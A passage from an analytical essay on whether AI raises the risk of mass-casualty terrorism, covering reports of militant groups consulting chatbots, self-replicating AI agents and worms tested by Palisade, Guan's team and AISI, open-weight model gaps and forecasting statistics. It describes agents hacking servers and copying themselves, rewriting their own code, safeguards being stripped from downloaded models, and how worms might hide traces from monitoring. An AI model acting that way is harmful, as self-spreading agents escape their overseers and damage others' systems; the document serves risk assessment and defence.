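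One episode shows the limits of AI advice. The Islamic State's Nigerian faction asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches, a stunt its members had seen in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former fighter told Juelich that "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But the motorcyclists had AI's advice and still learned by trial and error. The faction could accept those deaths because it had other fighters, which a lone plotter does not.

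Juelich's interviews are good evidence that the factions used AI in an organised way, since members of rival groups described similar arrangements. They are weaker evidence that AI made the groups more dangerous. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved their capabilities, or claim that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members said that their bombs became more powerful, but foreign operatives were helping the factions in the same years, and a fighter would find it hard to tell how much each had contributed. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that what was new was being able to get step-by-step instructions and ask specific questions. Her interviews covered the period up to 2024, except for one man who could speak about 2025, so AI companies' safeguards may have improved since.

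None of the AI use she found involved weapons of mass destruction. The Decoder quotes her finding that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and that its use of AI "remains conventional". She calls this a warning. The earlier record would also lead one to expect conventional use, since these fighters were trying to win a war and used AI on the weapons they already had.

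DW, the German broadcaster, reports that researchers believe an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify its drones. It also describes extremist Telegram channels whose members share prompts and split the cost of chatbot subscriptions. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Yuri Neves of Moonshot, which works against online extremism, asks whether AI gives plotters information they could not have found otherwise. Much of the information on bomb-making was already online.

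Sceptics expect the pattern to last because terrorists usually favour tools that are cheap, easy to get and reliable. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bomb timers from a Swiss gadget that reminded motorists their parking was about to expire. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian apply this history to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. They expect extremists to rely on commercial and open-source products, and the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

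However, chatbots meet the sceptics' test of accessibility because they are cheap, available almost everywhere and simple to use. The preference for accessible tools therefore explains why terrorists have taken up chatbots but not yet used them for biological weapons, which remain difficult to make even with good advice. If AI made biological work as easy and dependable as bomb-making, that preference would no longer steer terrorists away from it.

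Wells and Juelich may disagree less than they seem to, because terrorists can adopt AI quickly for ordinary tasks but slowly, or not at all, for weapons of mass destruction. Alarm about mass death concerns only their use of AI for such weapons, and so far there is little public evidence of that.

### What advice can remove and what it cannot

The table compares the obstacles that stopped earlier plotters with what an AI adviser could do about each.

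| Obstacle | What advice can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of written knowledge | Explain and answer follow-up questions | Little, for someone with scientific training |
| Lack of practical skill | Suggest why something went wrong | The practice itself, and an honest account of what happened |
| No specialist in the group | Stand in for some of the expert's knowledge | The expert's hands and experience |
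| Materials | Very little | Fissile material, and sellers who may be police officers |
| Poor organisation | Help with plans and schedules | Leaders who ignore bad news or promote the wrong people |
| Exposure to the police | Replace some conversations with possible informants | Purchases, injuries, accidents and suspicious neighbours |

AI may help a lone plotter most by making it easier to keep a plot secret. Several American plotters sought help from people who turned out to be informants or undercover officers, which cannot happen to someone who asks only an AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) similarly write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI combines the adaptability of human guidance with the security of working alone.

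Asking an AI for help may still expose a plotter, however. A company that runs a chatbot can read the conversations and report them, and investigators can recover them from a suspect's computer. If the plotter runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company sees the conversations, but investigators can still recover them. Neither kind of model hides purchases. A British or American intelligence agency noticed Sief Allah Hammami's online shopping in 2018, and he would have had to buy the same things even with an AI's advice.

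Advice from an AI model can also help a group avoid choosing between competence and secrecy. Aum Shinrikyo gave its projects to trusted believers because it could not safely hire strangers. A group that consults a model doesn't have to trust an outside specialist with its plans. But the model replaces only the specialist's knowledge. The mustard agent, the anthrax and the sarin all required people to do physical work in a particular place, and the work or the place often attracted neighbours, soldiers or police.

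Kempkey and colleagues separate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, while physical obstacles limit how severe an attack can be. They estimate only the direction of these changes, not their size, and the estimates depend on terrorists getting access to sufficiently capable systems. The judgement about success seems too simple for weapons of mass destruction. Physical obstacles should hold down the success rate as well as the severity, because a plotter who can't make a working chemical or biological agent has failed altogether.

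Many more attempts would matter even if most of them failed, because a few might succeed by luck. An amateur who trusts a chatbot's answers may begin a project that he would otherwise have dropped for lack of confidence. Some of the answers will be wrong, and he often won't be able to tell which. This would probably lead to more cases like Hammami's, where a plotter gets further than amateurs usually did but still can't tell whether his product works. Police would catch some of these people because of their mistakes.

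AI also makes conventional attacks easier. Boko Haram's units used chatbots to build stronger bombs and plan better raids. A plotter choosing between a biological weapon and a bomb can get AI help with either, but the bomb is the only one he can finish soon and test himself.

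## Which of the old obstacles would face someone releasing a destructive AI agent?

Software is another weapon that a plotter can finish quickly and test alone, and people have released destructive software for decades. Much of it consists of worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Another worm, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by fixing the flaws it exploits. A worm that contains an AI model could work out a new attack for each machine.

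Someone who released such an agent would meet some of the obstacles that stopped Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and would avoid others.

| Obstacle | In a CBRN plot | In the release of an AI agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Poisons, organisms or fissile material | A downloaded model, and rented or stolen computers | Changes form |
| Tacit knowledge | Practice in a laboratory or a plant | Practice at making an agent work reliably | Stays for the builder, shrinks for anyone who copies the result |
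| Testing | Slow, ambiguous and likely to attract notice | Quick and private, on the tester's own machines | Shrinks |
| Production | A new batch or bomb for every plotter | Copying a file | Disappears |
| Delivery | Getting the agent into many people | Reaching machines, then harming people through them | Shrinks for machines, stays for people |
| Secrecy | Purchases, smells, accidents and informants | Little to notice before the release, much more afterwards | Changes form |
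| Control of the result | Accidents, wind and contagion | An agent that nobody can call back | Stays |

Someone releasing an AI agent needs no poison, only a model and computers to run it, and anyone can legally rent computers. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that an autonomous weapon that escapes its owners soon runs out of fuel, ammunition and maintenance, while software can copy itself and keep attacking. They were writing about agents that armies might build, but the point also applies to an agent released by a private person or group. The agent still depends on a supply of computers, and it stops if it loses them.

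Building an agent takes practical skill. A model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, software that gives it tools, keeps a record of what it has found and prompts it for the next step. Building a good harness for a hard task takes experience and many attempts. But a harness is code, so anyone who copies it gets much of what its builder learned. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist, Seiichi Endo, had no similar way to acquire a bacteriologist's skill at growing bacteria.

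Endo's colleagues argued over whether the material or the spraying equipment was at fault. Someone building an AI agent can test it on his own machines, read a record of every step and try again without making anyone ill. But these tests can't show how the agent would do against a network that other people are defending. Trying it on such a network is itself an attack and may alert the defenders.

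Delivery gets only partly easier. An agent can reach machines in any country over a network, but to kill many people it would have to disrupt something their lives depend on, such as hospitals or a water supply, for long enough. The published experiments with self-copying agents measured how far the agents spread and did not test whether they could cause that sort of harm.

Someone working alone with an open-weight model can stay hidden while he prepares, but the agent becomes conspicuous once he releases it. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that researchers at Anthropic expect an agent carrying its own model to send files of several gigabytes to each new machine. They think the agent would face a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours defenders.

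Terrorists have often had poor control over the effects of their weapons. At Matsumoto, the wind carried Aum Shinrikyo's sarin away from the judges it was meant for, and the gas killed their neighbours. Software can also harm unintended targets. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, criminals used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network in 2016. They also hit a company that many other websites relied on, and Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went offline for many users. An AI agent may also change its own behaviour. In Guan's experiments, the agent several times rewrote its own code after an attempt failed. A releaser who wants indiscriminate damage may not care about losing control, but one with supporters or territory to protect probably would.

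### Copying as the main difference

Every group in the historical record had to solve the same problems for itself. The sarin that Masami Tsuchiya made for Aum Shinrikyo did not help al-Qaeda, whose staff were complaining about amateurs four years after the Tokyo attack. Ricin instructions circulate online, but each reader still has to make the poison. An AI agent can do the work as well as describe it, so one skilled builder can pass that skill on to people who lack it.

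Contagious pathogens are a partial exception because they also copy themselves. But a plotter still has to obtain a live sample and keep it dangerous, and organisms can change or die in storage. A stored AI agent can run exactly as it did years earlier, though its targets may have changed.

An invented example shows how copying changes the risk. Suppose 100 plotters each have a 0.1 percent chance of building a weapon and, if they have one, a 50 percent chance of using it successfully. If each has to build his own, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent, and the average number of successful attacks is 0.05. Now suppose the first person to build the weapon gives it to the others. The chance that somebody builds it is about 9.5 percent, and about 50 of the 100 would then succeed. The chance of at least one success only doubles, but the average number of successful attacks rises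 almost a hundredfold, to about 4.8.

Someone outside the plot could build the agent, such as a criminal who wants money, an engineer in a state's secret service, or a researcher whose code leaks. Few people have both the skill and the wish to cause mass death. This rarity offers less protection when agents can be copied, because the skill and the wish can then belong to people who have never met. Guan's team seems to have had this in mind when it withheld its harness and the name of its model, and offered access only to researchers its university approves.

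Copying also helps defenders, who can distribute one repair to millions of machines and use the traces left by one copy to recognise others. These measures have usually been enough against ordinary worms eventually. They would be less effective against an agent that looks for another way in when defenders close the first, although copies with the same model and harness would share many behaviours and faults.

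Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who studied Mirai, doubts that adaptability is new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. He told Engadget that AI would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" by taking over that work. His view fits the copying argument, since many more people can attempt a task when it takes them much less work.

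### Models that copy themselves

In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the first of two studies that tested much of this directly. The researchers gave each agent one instruction, to break into a named web server and set up a working copy of an AI model and its harness there. They counted a run as a success if the copy on the new machine answered a request. The project included more than 1,000 runs.

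Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81 percent. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in two of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. The researchers did not have the files for these closed models, so the agents installed an open-weight model instead of copying themselves.

The larger open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, copied itself in nine of 47 runs, and the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48, using one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the larger model's success rate from 19 to 7 percent and the smaller one's from 33 to 27 percent.

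Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started the smaller open-weight model on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction and did not intervene again. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The team then stopped the experiment.

The researchers demonstrated that chain only once, and the agents usually failed in repeated trials. The larger open-weight model copied itself to the first target in 19 percent of runs, to the second in 9 percent and to the third in 6 percent. If those rates held for a single agent attempting all three, it would finish the chain about once in 1,000 tries. The smaller model might do better, but the researchers did not publish separate rates for its later steps.

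An agent's numbers grow only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. A copy needs about three suitable targets to replace itself if each attempt has a 33 percent chance of success, and about 17 if the chance is 6 percent. Suitable targets are rare, because a machine has to be reachable, poorly protected and equipped with powerful chips. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside a laboratory, but they did not test this step, because they told the agent where to go.

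### A worm that adapts

Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, did let their agent, a worm, look for targets. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They released the worm 15 times and left it alone for seven days each time. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

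On average the worm took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 percent, and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent. The paper gives the share it controlled as 73.8 percent, which seems to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm had correctly identified.

The worm's individual attempts often failed. It identified the flaw in 82 percent of attempts but took control in only 44 percent. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88 percent of the time. It spread widely despite these failures because other copies kept retrying the difficult machines. If attempts were independent, three tries at 44 percent would give an 82 percent chance of at least one success. Aum Shinrikyo needed months for each new attempt, whereas the worm could try again whenever a copy was free.

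Three machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, too late to be in the training data of the worm's model. When the team gave the agent published information about those flaws, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This matters because many organisations are slow to repair their systems. A repair for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months before either struck.

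The experiment was more favourable to the worm in one important respect. The team had 30 GPUs, so in the main runs every copy used a shared pool of them instead of setting up its own model on a captured machine. In a separate test, setting up a model on a captured machine worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers accept that their spreading times may be optimistic. The number of infected machines also rose roughly in a straight line and then slowed, whereas an epidemic usually accelerates at first. The shared GPUs may explain this, or the network may have been too small to show any acceleration.

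### How well defended were the test networks?

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, acknowledged that Palisade's research has value but said its test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes his comments from *The Guardian*.

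The researchers largely agree. Palisade's targets each had one easily exploited flaw and no protective software. Every machine in Guan's network had at least one planted flaw. The network had no antivirus software or monitoring, and no internal barriers, so every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and write that even basic barriers would substantially limit the worm. They also gave the worm no way to hide, to make it less useful to criminals.

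Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs harder tests. One of its test networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on this network, shortly before the planned release of the model's files (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

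A later AISI network, Zero Energy, imitates a company with much better protection and has no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

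| Test network | Weaknesses | Automated protection | People defending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's servers | One easy flaw in each | None | None | An open-weight model copied itself in up to 33% of runs |
| The 33-machine network | At least one in every machine | None | None | An open-weight model spread to 62% of machines in a week |
| The Last Ones | A planned route | None | None | An open-weight model finished one run in ten |
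| Zero Energy | None planted | Yes | None | Two closed models succeeded in every completed run |

Nobody was defending any of these networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the Zero Energy result a significant step up, but warned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The open-weight results, which matter most for someone releasing an agent, all come from the three weaker networks. They are good evidence that such agents can spread through neglected systems, but poor evidence of how they would fare against banks or power companies.

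### Computing power and money

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, doubts that large models could spread this way. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he says that copying a full AI model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs too many resources to do it feasibly. Other experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Palisade's larger open-weight model was about 119 gigabytes.

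The objection is strong for the largest models, but the smaller model in Palisade's tests did better than the 119-gigabyte one and needed half as many GPUs. Guan's worm also partly avoided the problem, because copies on weak devices sent their queries to copies on machines with powerful chips. Only five of the 33 machines were classed as having such chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes experiments in running AI models on cheap household devices, which Anthropic published in October 2026. One small open-weight model set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a somewhat larger model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, but together the boxes produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, 100,000 tokens would take about three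 days, and Guan's worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target.

In another experiment, an agent had to spread across eight simulated devices. The very large open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, but it ran on a separate server because it was too big for the devices. No other open-weight model finished without its help. For now, models that can do this are too big to run on cheap devices.

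Anthropic thinks small models might overcome this by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic might know more than he does. Bailey also expects self-replicating models to arrive but found Anthropic's demonstration unconvincing, partly because the simulated devices were trivial to break into.

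Getting started costs little. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run the smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $170 to $340 a week. Al-Qaeda's reported budget for its Yogurt Project, $2,000 to $4,000, would pay for about six weeks or more. Once a worm is running on its victims' computers, it costs its releaser nothing. Development is more expensive because it takes test machines and a lot of time, but only one builder has to pay for it.

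### Downloadable models and the lag behind the best

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, and that people who have its files can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Refusals are also unreliable. Palisade's larger model refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 327 of 421 against the third. For someone releasing a destructive agent, getting a model without effective safeguards is therefore hardly an obstacle any more, and the capability of the available models matters more.

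AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for cyber work, performed about as well on 70 separate tasks as closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it matched a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But AISI warned that two closed models released in April 2026 were unusually large advances, and that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them as quickly.

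The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published the same month, supported that caution. On average, the model reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the leading closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

Two newer comparisons differ on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research organisation Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap in two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report from November 2026, an open-weight DeepSeek model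 met 73 percent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 percent. In the harder network, DeepSeek scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

A score doesn't convert directly into months, so Vals may not contradict Epoch. The best estimate of the gap seems to be about half a year, and there is no good evidence that it has kept shrinking since July. If the gap holds, a model that can solve Zero Energy will be available for anyone to download in the first half of 2027. Defenders would have had about six months to find and repair weaknesses with the closed models first.

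### Defenders, and agents that lose the thread

Guan's worm took about five days to reach half of the network, much longer than a conventional worm would, because it had to work out each attack. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be too late to stop the worm from spreading that far. But that median includes intruders who try to hide, while the worm left consistent traces that ordinary monitoring could pick up. A malicious builder could make the worm hide its traces, though that would probably slow it down.

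Guan and colleagues also argue that shutting down some infected machines would not stop the worm, since the remaining copies could reinfect them. That follows from the design, but no one was removing copies during the experiment. In a real outbreak, defenders could disconnect networks, block traffic, repair flaws and restore machines from backups while the worm spread.

It is uncertain how quickly defenders could repair the flaws that a destructive agent might exploit. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes a wave of critical software flaws that came to light in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were under strain, but sees this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing the internet's weak points. He also expects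 the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Someone releasing a destructive agent would benefit most while flaws are public but many organisations have not yet repaired them.

The agents also fail through their own mistakes. Guan and colleagues report that small models repeat approaches that have already failed and lose track of information they found earlier. In two-thirds of the worm's failures to take control, it chose a suitable approach but the code was faulty. Palisade's larger open-weight model gained control of the target in 64 percent of runs but finished the job in only 19 percent, and most of that drop came after it had to hand the work to a second agent. AISI could not tell whether models stall on The Last Ones because they lack technical skill or because they cannot sustain a long plan.

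The risk of a fatal mistake adds up over time. If an agent had a 99 percent chance of getting through each hour without one, it would have about an 18 percent chance of lasting a week and less than one chance in 1,000 of lasting a month. With 20 independent copies, the chance that at least one would last the week is about 98 percent. But the copies would have the same model and harness, so a mistake that stopped one might stop many of them. The longest of these experiments ran for seven days, so none tested whether an agent could survive for months.

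### How many people could do it without expert help?

None of these studies tested which obstacles someone releasing a destructive agent would face, because researchers built and ran every agent. Palisade used freely available, general-purpose harnesses without adapting them to the task, so a person with modest skills could probably start an agent that attacks a badly protected server. However, that agent would have to find its own targets and would probably fail within hours or days.

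A lasting agent is much harder to make. Guan's team needed a purpose-built harness to keep a small model active for a week, and the researchers who designed it specialise in AI and computer security. The small models Anthropic tested could not finish even a simplified sequence by themselves. Today, probably only a small minority of security specialists could turn a downloaded model into an agent that survives against active defenders, and possibly nobody can yet.

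The number of people able to release a destructive agent would rise abruptly if someone published a finished one. The invented figure used earlier was that one person in a million, or about 8,000 worldwide, would seriously try to kill thousands. If one person in 10,000 could build a lasting agent, we would expect about one of those 8,000 to have the ability. If someone else published an agent that one person in 20 could run, about 400 of them could use it, though it would have only the destructive power its builder had given it.

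A trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in biology would help replace these invented figures. Researchers could give beginners an open-weight model and an isolated network with people defending it, then count how many produced an agent that lasted a week. They would have to repeat the trial with each generation of models, since the success rate of Anthropic's models in Palisade's test rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months.

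## What does the record predict about releasers, and how firmly?

Until somebody runs such a trial, the best evidence about releasers is what earlier plotters did, and most of them failed. START's 593 events caused only 546 known deaths in total, so no single event is known to have killed a thousand people.

### What a run of failures can prove

Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation called the rule of three. If something has never happened in n trials, then 3 divided by n is roughly the highest chance per trial that still fits the record, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each trial has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

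(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 593 events, this gives a ceiling of about 0.5 percent per event. START has recorded at most ten events a year since 2017, and at ten a year the ceiling is about 5 percent a year, or about 40 percent over a decade. The count alone therefore can't rule out a 40 percent chance that terrorists will kill a thousand people with such a weapon in the next ten years.

The true figure is probably well below the ceiling. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess of 1 ÷ (n + 2) for the chance of success. That is about 0.17 percent per event, or 1.7 percent a year. But the rule makes the unrealistic assumption that we thought every possible chance equally likely before seeing any evidence.

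The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Many of the 593 events were only talk or failed purchases, and counting just the 284 attacks and attempts raises the ceiling to about 1.1 percent. The most informative trials are probably the three serious programmes that had years to work: Aum Shinrikyo's, al-Qaeda's in Afghanistan and the Islamic State's in Mosul. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, but the full formula gives a ceiling of about 63 percent, so three failures are statistically compatible with such groups succeeding more than half the time. What historians know about why those groups failed is much better evidence than the number of failures.

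The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance, that trials don't affect one another, and that future trials will resemble past ones. The last assumption matters most for AI. For example, if a ferry has made 593 summer crossings without sinking, its record gives a good upper bound on the risk of sinking during a crossing next summer, but a poor one for a crossing in January.

The number of attempts can also change quickly. Kempkey and colleagues' paper on smaller conflicts cites figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. A forecast for 2022 based on the 2020 count would have been too low by a factor of more than 40.

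Attempts to release AI agents could multiply in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people a year released one, each with a 0.05 percent chance (a tenth of the ceiling) of causing mass death. The chance of at least one success would be about 39 percent a year. The CBRN record is reassuring partly because few people tried.

### How earlier forecasts did

Experts have forecast attacks with weapons of mass destruction for decades, and some of their deadlines have passed. The best-known forecast came from the WMD Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2007. In December 2008 its nine members unanimously declared that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would "more likely than not" use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. They thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The commission's 2010 progress report, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism*, repeated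 the forecast.

Graham Allison, a member of the commission, described its work in the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*. The commissioners and their staff talked to more than 250 experts, but most commissioners were not experts themselves. They had decided at the outset to aim for a unanimous report, which Allison said was at some points "challenging in the extreme". The unanimous wording does not show how much the members disagreed. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected at the time that the report did not try to explain how the commission had arrived at "more likely than not".

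The 2010 progress report does give four grounds: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, al-Qaeda had the reach and organisation to use them, and the opportunities to acquire them were growing. Two of the four concern what terrorists wanted. The commissioners contradicted themselves on what terrorists could do. They wrote that biological weapons were "well within" al-Qaeda's present capabilities, and then that al-Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists, which implies that it did not have the capability yet. The commissioners identified the step where earlier programmes had got stuck, but they gave no reason to think al-Qaeda would get past it.

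In *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (2014), Al Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center, checked the forecast a few days after its deadline. He found no attack with a weapon of mass destruction anywhere, unless one used the FBI's very broad definition, but he doubted that government policy deserved the credit. He wrote that the campaign against al-Qaeda might have weakened plans for such attacks, or that the groups might never have been very interested or capable.

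Bergen had judged the forecast differently in his 2010 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, calling it "simultaneously true but also somewhat trivial" because terrorists had already carried out crude chemical and biological attacks. The forecast was unnecessary if the commission meant crude attacks and wrong if it meant mass killing, which did not happen.

The forecast included the condition "unless the world acts," so it could still be defended if governments had then acted decisively. But the commissioners reported in January 2010 that governments had not. They gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and wrote that the risk had continued to grow.

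A single failed forecast of this kind, like Allison's lost bet, is weak evidence. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) contains more forecasts to score. Senator Richard Lugar, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 security experts, and 85 answered. The percentages below are average answers, with medians in brackets.

| Attack somewhere in the world | Chance within five years | Chance within ten years | What had happened by 2015 |
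|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by a government or terrorists | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | None |
| Major biological attack by terrorists with "numerous fatalities" | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | None known |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists with "numerous fatalities" | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | Depends on what "numerous" means |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | None |

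A 10 percent risk usually passes without an attack, so a quiet period doesn't by itself disprove a low forecast. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested otherwise in December 2009, saying that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The combined forecast is a better test. Lugar put the risk of at least one of the four attacks within ten years at up to 70 percent, which leaves at least a 30 percent chance of none.

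Suppose someone in 2005 had given equal weight to that 70 percent and to a sceptic's 5 percent. A decade without an attack was about three times as likely on the sceptic's figure, so by 2015 this person should have favoured the sceptic by about three to one. A second such decade at the same rates would make it about ten to one. The result is a little less clear if chemical attacks count, but a few deaths from chlorine in Iraq would hardly have been what most respondents had in mind.

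The survey also asked how many more countries would get nuclear weapons within ten years. On average, the experts expected four. At most one country did, North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. Of the 77 experts who answered, 69 had expected at least two, which suggests that people who work on these dangers tend to overestimate how fast they will arrive.

Even a carefully worded prediction can be hard to score. The astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. UnHerd reported after the deadline that the bet was still open, because people disputed whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. If it had, Rees would win because of an accident, and his win would be no evidence about terrorists.

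The sceptics' forecasts have done better so far. In 2010 Bergen predicted that al-Qaeda would keep to hijackings, truck bombs and suicide attacks, and that any chemical, biological or radiological weapon it did use would be crude and kill few people. That has held for 16 years. However, forecasting that a rare event will not happen is usually safe, and Bergen now expects AI and synthetic biology to change that pattern. The sceptics' success is a good reason to discount confident warnings based mainly on what terrorists want, but a weaker reason to trust sceptics about a technology that did not exist when they made their forecasts.

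### Five predictions

Earlier plots support five predictions about people who will try to release destructive AI agents.

| Prediction | Basis in the CBRN record | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Far more people will declare the wish than will manage a working release | 309 of 593 events ended before any attempt | Most declared releases produce an agent that keeps running for days on other people's machines |
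| Most releasers will use ready-made tools and do little harm | Common chemicals predominate, and START confirmed a death from the agent in only 65 of 284 attacks and attempts | Beginners repeatedly cause serious harm with tools they copied |
| Insiders and professionals will build the few dangerous agents | Ivins, if the FBI was right, and Aum Shinrikyo's one good chemist | Amateurs build dangerous agents without expert help |
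| Committed people will try again | Aum Shinrikyo returned to these weapons after every failure | Groups with money and time give up after one failed release |
| People whose goal is harm will switch to something simpler | At least 12 conventional plots followed 32 abandoned ones | People who could use a bomb or ordinary malicious software persist with agents that keep failing |

To test these predictions fairly, somebody would have to list attempted releases, including the failures, as START does for CBRN plots. News reports alone would make releasers look more capable than they are, because failures such as an agent crashing on its owner's laptop are rarely reported.

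The first prediction is the firmest, because it rests on hundreds of cases and because talking about destruction is easier than causing it. But a larger share of the people who talk about releasing a destructive AI agent will probably try it, because they can start one in an evening, whereas someone who wants to make a poison faces weeks of work and may lose interest. Most of those attempts will probably be feeble.

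The second prediction links ready-made tools to little harm, and that link may not last. A plotter who bought an industrial chemical got a weak weapon, but someone who copies an AI agent gets one as capable as the original. The harm will therefore stay small only while the agents in circulation are weak or defenders can cope with them.

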